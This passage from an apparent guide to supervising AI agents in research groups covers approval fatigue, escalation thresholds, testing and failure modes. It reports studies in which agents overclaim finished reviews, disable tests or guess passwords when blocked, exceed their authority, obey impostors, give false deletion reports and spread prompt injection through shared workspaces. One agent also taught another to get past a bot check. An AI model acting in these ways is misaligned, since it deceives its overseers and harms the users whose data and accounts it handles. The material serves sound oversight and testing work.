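Answering the top three questions takes all 24 of Tomas's minutes and avoids an average loss of 120 minutes. If he instead began with the questions his agent was least sure about, he would answer four in 17 minutes, have too little time left for the question about planned visits, and avoid a loss of only 74 minutes.

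The ranking and the lower threshold lead to the same choice here. Counting a 6-minute answer as 18 minutes treats each minute of Tomas's time as three. Each of the top three questions saves more than three minutes for every minute he spends answering, so the agent asks those and decides the other two itself.

Batching questions saves time because people need a while to find their place and return to their own work. If a separate question takes 6 minutes, 4 of which go to this switching, ten separate questions take an hour, while two batches of five take 2 × 4 + 10 × 2 = 28 minutes. But a question in a batch has to wait, and meanwhile the agent may build on a guess. The agent should send a question immediately if other work depends on the answer. Batches should also be short, because people answer long runs of requests less carefully.

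### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

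Anthropic used this result to justify a change to its own product, and the testers risked little because the projects weren't theirs. People who had clicked through 50 requests may also have been less careful from the start. Still, real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the contrast suggests people engage more with a question about the plan than with 50 questions about its steps.

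In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A group that uses Claude should check this setting, because an agent that used to ask before each action may now leave the decision to the classifier.

Sending people fewer requests doesn't guarantee that they will read them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

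| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks the user about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules decide | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

In the last arrangement, participants set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action didn't see requests for it, and Yan didn't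 assign every participant at random.

The model in the second arrangement referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved 46.1% of these requests. An agent can ask at the right moment and still get careless approval. If a group already knows it would refuse an action, it should forbid that action, as Mei's mandate does for patient-level data.

Yan's participants stopped far more unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's sessions were short, and each request described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Unwanted actions were also common, so participants had more reason to look for them.

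### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by their number of sessions. Those with fewer than 50 let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (the period from an instruction until the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

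This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they preferred. The approval data include only accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 averaged about five a day and was probably unusual from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The number of interruptions also doesn't show how many errors users missed.

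Reviewers of finished work seem to become more lenient as they review more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. It rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about all code.

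The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. The change is also modest, at a quarter of a standard deviation (*Beyond Lexical Metrics*, 2026). The same paper suggests that simple statistics on the wording of comments may be too coarse to detect any matching change in how people write reviews.

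Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. Only Tomas can do the statistical review in Mei's group, so the group can't rotate it, but he can check his own record. If he has approved the last 40 requests unchanged, either his agent no longer needs to ask or he no longer reads them. He can find out which by carefully rechecking a few. The agent shouldn't decide this for him. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish.

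### A research sprint at Microsoft

Review is harder when several people each work with their own AI. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a session in which twelve researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot. An observer in each team logged the interactions with AI and what the team did with the output. Across the 33 logged interactions, the teams accepted one output unchanged, modified five and rejected none. The observers recorded no outcome for the other 27.

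Sankaran and Banerjee propose two mechanisms. The first is a "consumption bottleneck", in which AI produces material faster than the team can evaluate it. All three teams complained of this, and one decided after about half an hour not to use AI to design its experiment. The second is "AI-induced research silos", in which people work things out in private sessions with AI, so their colleagues see the conclusions without the context. In one team, Claude drafted a summary of the hypothesis with so many unexplained acronyms that other members struggled to understand it.

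The pilot can't establish either mechanism, because no team worked without AI. The deadline, unclear roles or an unfamiliar way of working might have caused the same problems. Where outcomes are missing, people may have evaluated the output and decided privately, or the observers may have been too busy to record it. Twelve people probably also used AI more than 33 times in 100 minutes. Nobody scored the papers, so the full title's claim that the research didn't work goes beyond the evidence. The assigned topic, how to find gaps in a research idea when people work with agents, may also have made the participants quick to notice such gaps in their own work.

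In a controlled experiment, researchers could give some teams private assistants and others a shared one, set the same deadline, and measure how much of the output each team evaluates together. In another, they could compare how much colleagues talk to each other with and without AI. Sankaran and Banerjee also suggest shared checkpoints and batching or limiting unreviewed output, but they haven't tested these measures. For Mei's group, a checkpoint could take just ten minutes of the weekly call, when the three would discuss results that only one of them has seen.

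### What a good request contains

Approval requests often leave out information the user needs to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80, users had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31, the request didn't make the action's effects clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

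A good request should contain:

- one decision, with the available options
- what each option would change, and for whom
- the evidence, with a link to it, and the agent's doubts
- whether someone can undo the action
- the deadline and the default, as the group's agreement already requires

Suppose Mei's agent wants to update a table. It could write, "Replace table 2 with the version Ruth sent this morning? Three percentages would change, and the second paragraph of the results would no longer match. The old table stays in the version history. If you don't answer by four, I'll leave the draft as it is." With links to both tables, Mei could check this in a minute. If the agent only asked "Run update_tables.py?", she would have almost no information to base her decision on.

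More explanation isn't always better. Sankaran and Banerjee cite research in which explanations made people accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. They also cite research in which explanations reduced overreliance by making the advice easier to check. The agent should therefore give Mei something to compare and leave out any argument for saying yes.

*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes a review sheet that showed two reviewers each finding, its source and the agent's reasoning, and left out details that wouldn't help them judge. The reviewers opened the source before recording a decision. They didn't check publications one by one, because the agent had taken these directly from bibliographic databases. This saves a lot of time, but it works only if the agent has identified the right author. If it has confused two people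 with the same name, the list will contain genuine records of someone else's publications.

### Alternatives to approving every result

Stemma requires a person to approve every result, which Cosme Llópez considers a safe starting point for a small group. Anthropic's autonomy study argues against making people approve every action, because this would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommends ensuring that people can monitor an agent and intervene instead.

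These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a single result may take hundreds of actions. Tomas can carefully read five proposed changes a day, but not 600 actions. Monitoring also works best where errors are easy to see. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, whereas checking an agent's work in medicine or law may take a lot of effort. Monitoring doesn't help with disclosures, because nobody can undo them. Even in its announcement of auto mode, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

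With sampling, people review a few randomly chosen results instead of all of them. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), agents selected and read papers for a meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages. Another agent, built on a different company's model, audited separate samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full text. The full-text disagreements arose because it couldn't open the papers. The researchers treat their own checks as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

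Checking a sample of 30 usually catches common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose Mei's agent copies 300 numbers into the paper. If 10% are wrong, a random check of 30 finds at least one error about 96% of the time. If only one is wrong, the check has a 10% chance of finding it. Even if Mei finds no errors in the sample, she can't rule out an error rate just under 10% at 95% confidence. She should draw the sample herself, because her agent might leave out the numbers it had trouble with.

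A formal check is better for copied numbers, since a simple program can compare all 300 with Ruth's tables. In mathematics, a proof assistant can verify every step of a formal proof, so a person only has to review the definitions and assumptions and confirm that the formal statement is the one the authors meant to prove. But if Tomas approves the analysis plan and nothing checks that the code follows it, the analysis that was run may not be the one he approved.

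Some systems ask for approval only at the start. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person approves the instructions for each run, and an agent then chooses a question and writes a paper about it. The person would also have decided any permission requests, but the agent made none. This takes very little of the person's time, but the lack of requests doesn't show whether the papers are right.

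The sleep project needs different checks for different kinds of work:

| Result | What a person reviews | What software checks | What both could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Tomas reviews the plan and the outlier rule | Tests of the code, and a second run that must give the same numbers | A mistake the tests don't cover |
| Numbers in the text | Nothing further | Every number against Ruth's tables | An error in the tables |
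| References | Mei reads 20 of the 60 at random, and all those behind the main claims | Whether each paper exists | A real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it |
| Interpretation | Mei reads every sentence | Nothing | A conclusion that Mei is too ready to believe |
| Sharing a figure or submitting the paper | Each person whose approval the mandate requires | Whether the files match the approved version | An approval given out of habit |

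## Testing whether agents ask when they should

Mei reads every question her agent sends, so she will notice the needless ones, but not the ones it should have asked and didn't, unless something goes wrong. To find these missed escalations, the group has to test the agent on decisions where group members already know whether a person was needed.

### The procedure

1. Collect decisions from the group's own records.
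2. Have the people each decision affected label whether it needed a human.
3. Add planted cases, which the group invents to cover rare but serious decisions.
4. Run the agent on all of them in a copy of the project, with its usual tools and memory.
5. Count the missed and needless escalations, and price both in minutes.
6. Adjust the threshold, the rules or the tools, and test again on new cases.
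7. Repeat the test after every change of model, memory or tools.

Mei's group first has to settle what counts as a decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes but made only two changes that mattered outside the run, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. The mistaken message gives an error rate of about 1% if all 98 actions count as decisions, but 50% if only the two changes do. The group should count only choices that change something other people rely on, pass on information, or settle a question of method.

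Labellers should work separately, before they learn what the agent did, because a harmless outcome tempts them to say that no question was needed. They should also record whether the agent lacked a fact or lacked permission, since the remedies differ. They will still disagree. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students labelled 156 short scenarios. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on seven. In a research group, a split usually means that the agent's mandate is unclear, so the labellers should clarify it before the test.

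Planted cases work best in pairs that differ in one detail. In one version, Mei asks her agent to update table 2 from Ruth's latest file, and the folder contains one such file. In the other, the folder contains two with the same date, and the agent should ask which to use. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 such pairs in *AgentAbstain* and gave credit only when an agent acted in the version where it should and held back in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that guesses without using the content can't score above 25% on average.

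Pairs also reveal agents that react to alarming words. Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that searched for risk words and other phrases, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of ten models did. But its decision changed within only 9 of 48 pairs. He wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so comparing it with the models isn't fair, but it shows that a policy can score well while ignoring what matters to the decision.

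Some gaps should become visible only once the work is under way. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. They also confirmed that models almost never succeeded without asking and usually succeeded with all the details supplied. Mei's group can also check that the agent succeeds when given the missing detail, because if it still fails, the case tests its ability and not its judgement about asking.

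A test has to have the agent carry out tasks, because asking it what it would do overstates how often it asks. All ten models Pochampally tested asked less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

Each case also needs several runs. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks, GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61.3% of single runs but scored 40.0% on a measure of reliability across three runs.

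### A worked example

Suppose the group tests an agent on 200 decisions, 40 of which would go wrong without a human. The agent asks about 50 of the decisions, including 30 of those 40.

| | Would go wrong without a human | Would go right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 30 | 20 (needless) | 50 |
| Agent acts | 10 (missed) | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The agent misses 10 of the 40 decisions that needed a human (25%) and asks needlessly on 20 of the other 160 (12.5%). Overall, it chooses correctly in 85% of cases, which is only slightly better than the 80% an agent would reach by never asking.

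Prices make the comparison clearer. If each request takes 10 minutes, each error loses 120, and people always answer correctly, the results are:

| Agent | Requests | Errors | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 400 |
| Tested | 50 | 10 | 1,700 |
| Always asks | 200 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Never asks | 0 | 40 | 4,800 |

The tested agent saves only 300 minutes compared with one that always asks. If an error lost more than 150 minutes, always asking would take less time.

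If the agent recorded its confidence each time, the group can work out what it would have done at other thresholds. Suppose that at a higher threshold it would have asked 90 times and caught 39 of the 40 errors. The total time lost would fall to 90 × 10 + 120 = 1,020 minutes. Trinh and colleagues instead use a score called Ask-F1, which combines the share of questions that were relevant with the share of gaps the agent asked about. In this example, Ask-F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.60, because it doesn't account for how much more time is lost to an error than to a question. The score is useful for comparing models when nobody knows how much time errors and questions take, but a group that has estimated those times should use them.

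Raising the threshold catches only errors the agent was unsure about. If it was 99% sure of a wrong answer, or never noticed that it faced a decision, the group needs a written rule or a limit on access. Three of Pochampally's models followed explicit rules about when to ask with at least 97.3% accuracy, and their few errors were needless questions. Performance may be worse in longer tasks. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, agents asked in only 78% of the action tasks where the user wanted to review first. The group should therefore test any new rule it writes.

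Testing a threshold requires fresh cases, because a threshold chosen to suit 200 decisions will look better on those 200 than on the next ones. Trinh and colleagues keep 100 of their tasks private for a similar reason.

An upgrade can make an agent worse at asking. Liu and colleagues found that successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back, while Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back. The software that runs the model also affects how often it exceeds its authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 14.0%, 13.5% and 18.9% of runs in three agent programs.

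### How many cases are enough

If the agent asks in all 60 planted cases that need a human, its true miss rate could still be just under 5%, because an agent that misses 5% of such cases would get through all 60 about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). To rule out a 1% miss rate, the group needs about 300 cases without a miss.

With 10 misses in 40 cases, the true miss rate in the worked example could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. If everything else stayed the same, the total time would be between about 1,200 and 2,400 minutes, so the test can't show that the agent is better than one that always asks.

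Companies can afford larger samples. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that experts assessed 722 segments of a customer-support agent's conversations and found critical errors in 0.7% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%), well below the acceptance limit of 5%.

Testing an agent on 60 different cases is more informative than running 20 cases three times each, because an agent that misunderstands a case once will probably misunderstand it again. *sudo L7* (2026), which gave coding agents three attempts at each of 60 tasks, makes this point about its own results. Treating all 180 attempts as independent gives a margin of error of about 7.3 percentage points, which the paper calls the optimistic case.

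Planted cases also distort the estimate of the total cost, because they contain far more difficult decisions than an ordinary week does. The group should use planted cases to estimate how often the agent misses each kind of decision, and use its own records to estimate how often each kind comes up.

Mei, Tomas and Ruth might manage 60 cases, which is enough to find a common fault but not to show that serious misses are rare. They should keep the always-ask rules for decisions where a 5% miss rate would be unacceptable, however well the test goes.

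### Thresholds that models bring with them

A new model already has a tendency to ask or to act, and users can't tell how strong it is without testing the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this tendency in eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. In four sets of tasks, the models had to predict decisions recorded from real people: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set, about whom a self-driving car should save, served as a check.

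Each scenario included a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The language model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. All eight language models escalated less as the hint became more accurate. The researchers fitted a line to this relationship for each model and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

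The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A model escalates when its confidence is below its threshold, so a higher threshold means more questions. The paper's introduction reverses this relationship. A threshold above 100% means that, by the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, so replacing it with the larger GPT-5-mini would have made an agent far more likely to act without asking.

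To estimate the models' own confidence, the researchers removed the hint and calculated which accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The method assumes that removing the hint changes only a model's confidence, but it may also change how the model interprets the task. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, yet it was among the most cautious models, the opposite of what its confidence alone would suggest.

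The researchers then tried to bring two of the models closer to the formula's threshold, which is 75% when an error is counted as four times as bad as a question. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the formula's.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

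The introduction also claims that stating the costs of a question and of an error has no effect by itself. This is roughly true of Qwen but not of GPT-5-mini, which improved by 11 points. For both models, combining stated costs with reasoning worked best. Mei can easily try this by writing both costs into her agent's instructions and leaving its reasoning switched on.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, had the largest effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint and compare the two expected costs. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98.3% of cases in each of the four main sets, including the film ratings, which were not in the training data.

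This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the hint gave the model its own accuracy, the hardest part of the calculation. Without the hint, the model had to guess its accuracy, and it scored 84% overall but only 48% to 68% when an error was four times as bad as a question. If an error is 50 times as bad, the model should act only when it is at least 98% likely to be right, so a model that optimistically guesses 85% will still ask, which is correct in most cases. If an error is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and the same guess makes the model act when it should ask. Mei's agent also has to guess, because it has no table showing how often she would agree to cut a paragraph.

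The tasks also had only two possible answers, and the prompt made it clear that there was a decision to make. A research agent has to notice by itself that choosing an outlier rule is a decision and that Tomas should make it. The models were fairly small, and most research groups will use stronger ones in late 2026. The particular thresholds don't carry over to those groups, but they still need to measure a model's tendency to ask before relying on it.

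### Longer tasks and newer models

Agents performed far worse when they had to notice the gaps themselves. In the database tasks of Trinh and colleagues, four models from early 2026 solved between 86% and 91% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the details. When they had to ask for missing details, they solved between 5% and 39%. In the programming tasks, the best result was 9%. The test's design magnifies the drop, because an agent must fill every gap to succeed. An agent that independently noticed each of four gaps 60% of the time would notice all four in 13% of tasks. Still, no model asked about more than 61% of the gaps. The simulated colleague also dismissed any question that didn't concern a planted gap, so a sensible extra question counted as needless.

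Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in 17 models. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and held back in 59% of those where they should have stopped or asked. The tasks came in pairs, with one version of each kind, and the best model handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models did worst on cases with conflicting evidence, averaging 28%, and research groups meet these cases most often. The models were hardly more careful with actions that changed something than with requests for a report.

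In many failures, the agent already had the information it needed to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software repairs and then blocked the work, for instance by making a file read-only. The analysis covered 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents had enough evidence of this after about 7.5 steps on average, but then made 39 more attempts. About a third continued until they ran out of steps, and some guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

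Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a human and told agents to use it for obstacles they couldn't remove. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe attempts after the evidence was clear fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. However, in ten runs the agent gave up on a temporary fault that another attempt would have cleared. The tool was enough for most models, but one small model rarely used it until a monitoring program reminded it of the errors it had already met. An AI judge found that 36% of the agents' handover reports described their progress incompletely. Mei's group should therefore score the agent's questions as well as whether it asked.

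Zhang and colleagues studied agents' actions beyond what the user had authorised. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented incidents and ran them with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The paper concludes that users can expect this in one of every five tasks they delegate, but the everyday rate is probably lower because every task in the study was built around a known temptation. In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under hostile instructions (17.6%). Planted cases should therefore include ordinary pressures, such as an approaching deadline, as well as hostile instructions.

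Agents that consulted the user before finishing went too far in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, the software and the field of work, though it could still reflect which tasks prompted questions. Their simulated user answered every question and refused every proposal that went too far. Real users are less reliable, and Yan's participants approved nearly half of such requests.

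Tests suggest that the newest models still often fail to ask when they should. In *sudo L7*, Claude Opus 5.5 responded to a request about splitting donations by building a second system, with 267 passing tests, for a feature the software already had. It should have pointed this out and asked what the user needed. In *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of information tasks and Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and only 24% were about something the user had left out.

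None of these tests involves several users with separate mandates. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that current benchmarks don't check whether authority stays within its limits along a chain of delegation, or whether an agent chose a good moment to interrupt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for a set of multi-agent tasks with agreed answers about which actions are authorised, and for tests to report wrongly refused requests alongside unauthorised actions. Until such a set exists, collaborators have to check one another's agents with their own test cases.

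### Checking a colleague's agent without reading its memory

Tomas has a legitimate interest in whether Mei's agent asks before it shares a figure, but no right to read her mailbox or her agent's private store. A shared decision log gives him part of the answer. For each decision, the agent records the date, the kind of decision, whether it asked, the role of the person it asked, and whether anyone later reversed the decision. It leaves out the content. Tomas can compare the log with what he received. If he has three figures and the log shows two approvals, Mei's agent probably failed to ask about one of them.

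The log won't include a decision that the agent didn't recognise as one, and Tomas can't check the log against messages sent to people outside the group. An agent can also file a decision under the wrong heading. The headings should be broad, because entries can reveal private information even when they leave out the content. If the log showed five questions to Ruth about "absence" in one week, her colleagues would learn more than she agreed to share.

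A group can test its agents with a shared set of planted cases, which don't depend on an agent's own account of its work. Each member uses invented data to write cases about the mistakes they most fear. Ruth might write one in which a colleague's agent politely asks for patient-level rows, and Tomas one in which a small change to the code alters the outlier rule. Everyone runs the full set on a copy of their own agent, with its real memory, and reports only whether it acted, asked or refused. With Mei's consent, Ruth could also send some invented requests to Mei's agent and check the responses herself instead of relying on Mei's report.

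Someone who knows the cases can pass by writing a rule for each one, without improving the agent in any other way, so each author should keep a few cases secret until the test. Shared cases also can't reveal faults that depend on one person's private information. If Mei's agent has stored that Tomas "approves everything", it may skip a question to him that every other agent would ask. Running the cases on a copy with an empty memory would hide this fault.

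A data steward or a colleague from another project can check for escalations the agent missed. The checker reads a random sample of the full records on Mei's own computer, under a duty of confidentiality, and tells the group only how many escalations the agent missed and of what kind. The sample must exclude anything the checker isn't allowed to see, such as confidential manuscripts Mei is reviewing.

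An outsider may not know enough about the project to recognise a missed escalation. Dropping a reading of 19 hours, for example, may look like routine data cleaning. Having an AI system do the checking would save time, but it would send Mei's records to another company. The system may also miss problems it wasn't told to look for. The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with a human on 97 of 100 runs, but both were looking for violations that the researchers had listed in advance.

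## Failures and how to repair them

Even a well-tested agent will make mistakes in a real project. The group often notices a mistake through a small sign, such as a colleague mentioning a fact that nobody told her.

### Where failures arise

| Failure | Sign | Safeguard | What the safeguard misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity or authority | A user finds an action in the log that they never requested | Agents check account identifiers, not names, and confirm unusual requests through a second channel | A stolen account, or a real colleague who lacks the authority |
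| Disclosure to the wrong person | Someone knows too much, or a message has an unexpected recipient | Limits on what the agent can read, and approval of the content and recipient | A secret the agent puts in its own words, or a recipient who keeps quiet |
| Hostile instructions in shared text | An agent does something unrelated to its task after reading a document | Only named people can edit the agents' rules, and risky actions need approval | Text that changes the agent's conclusions and not its actions |
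| False information in shared memory | Several agents repeat a claim, and all of them took it from one entry | Every entry names its source, and someone checks the source before relying on it | An error in the source |
| Duplicated or endless work | Two results arrive for one task, or messages and costs rise without a result | One owner per task, and limits on messages, time and money | Agents that waste their allowance |
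| False report of completion | The report links to no file, version or message | Someone checks the result itself | A result that exists but is incomplete |

A digital signature can prove who sent a message but not that the message is true, so an agent can verify the sender and still be wrong to act on what it receives. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule meetings for a professor and students. In one test, an agent passed on its user's false claim that the other person's existing appointment had been cancelled. The deception, which the researchers had refined on GPT-5.4, worked every time when both agents used that model and in 20% to 30% of runs when one of them used Claude Opus 4.8.

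An agent can disclose private information without an attacker or a difficult decision being involved. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent sometimes put up to fifty clients' addresses in one visible field, so every client could see who the others were. In otherwise identical runs it didn't, so a successful trial run is weak evidence that the next run will go well. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) cites a Guardian report from September 2026 that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house.

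Hostile instructions work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Hiding instructions in such documents is called prompt injection. In a group, the hidden text can seem more credible as agents pass it on. If Tomas's agent summarises a web page that contains an instruction and posts the summary in the shared workspace, Mei's agent receives the instruction from a colleague's agent instead of a stranger's website. Agents should treat everything in the workspace as information and never as orders. Models don't reliably do this, so limits on what agents can access are needed to contain the damage.

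False information spreads in the same way without bad intent. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, describe an agent that wrongly reported having no web access. Its browser was disabled, and it had overlooked another route. Other agents tend to accept such a report and stop trying.

Politeness can keep agents working indefinitely. When Chugh and colleagues had one professor's agent and one student's agent arrange a single meeting, the two exchanged 162 messages on average, largely because they kept acknowledging each other's acknowledgements. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a group of agents that kept planning a company outing after their user logged off, until they had used up $30 of credit. The user then limited each agent's turns, but the agents often used them to exchange compliments.

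Duplicated work often follows a technical fault. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents mishandled such faults in about half of the runs that contained one, averaged over 16 models. For example, an agent may repeat a change without checking whether the first attempt succeeded. If both requests carry the same number, the recipient can recognize the second as a duplicate and reject it.

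Agents' reports that they have finished a task are especially unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents had to review a set of files and left at least one unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, they claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. Software can record which files an agent opened, though an agent can open a file and still overlook what matters in it.

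### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports on two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tested six agents, often by trying to mislead them. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, could run commands freely, and could rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, the user it was supposed to act for, but other people and agents could also write to it by email or on Discord.

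The agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners. Doug and Mira ran commands and moved files for a researcher, although this didn't benefit their owner. After a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but when the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis provided it, including the number, bank details and medical information.

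Ash also failed to recognise an impostor. When a researcher changed his display name to the owner's, Ash noticed because the researcher's account identifier hadn't changed. But when he opened a new private chat under the same name, Ash accepted him as the owner, deleted its own memory and settings files at his request, and gave him administrative access.

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher's later edits led Ash to remove people from the chat server and try to make other agents shut down. When another agent asked about the rules, Ash sent it the link, which could have given the researcher influence over that agent too.

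Ash showed bad judgement and made a false report when a researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool to do this, so it reset its whole email setup with her approval but without asking its owner. It then announced that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

The agents behaved well in other cases. One refused to spread hidden instructions to other agents, even after more than 14 variations of a request that claimed false authority. Another wouldn't forge the sender of an email. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails, though it was technically able to. Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to Mira, and warned Mira about it. Mira stopped complying with such requests and asked their owner for guidance.

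Doug had learnt to download research papers with human help, and it also taught Mira to do so. Its first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the preprint server responded with a test for automated visitors. Mira reported what had gone wrong, and Doug suggested another address on the same server, which worked. Doug then explained how to install a browser. This cooperation was useful, but Doug had also suggested using a browser to get past the test, and a research group may not want its agents to teach each other to do that. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents can pass on unsafe practices in the same way as useful skills.

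### What the cases show about frequency

The study aimed to show that failures are possible, and a single case can prove that. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, or a success rate from the refusals, because the participants were trying to cause failures and the paper doesn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The study's agents also had far more access than Mei's mandate gives hers.

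Later work has measured rates for newer models, though not for the same cases. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents as 108 test scenarios, nearly all with a control that removed only the suspected cause. One scenario recreates an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database. The software's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work destroys real records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

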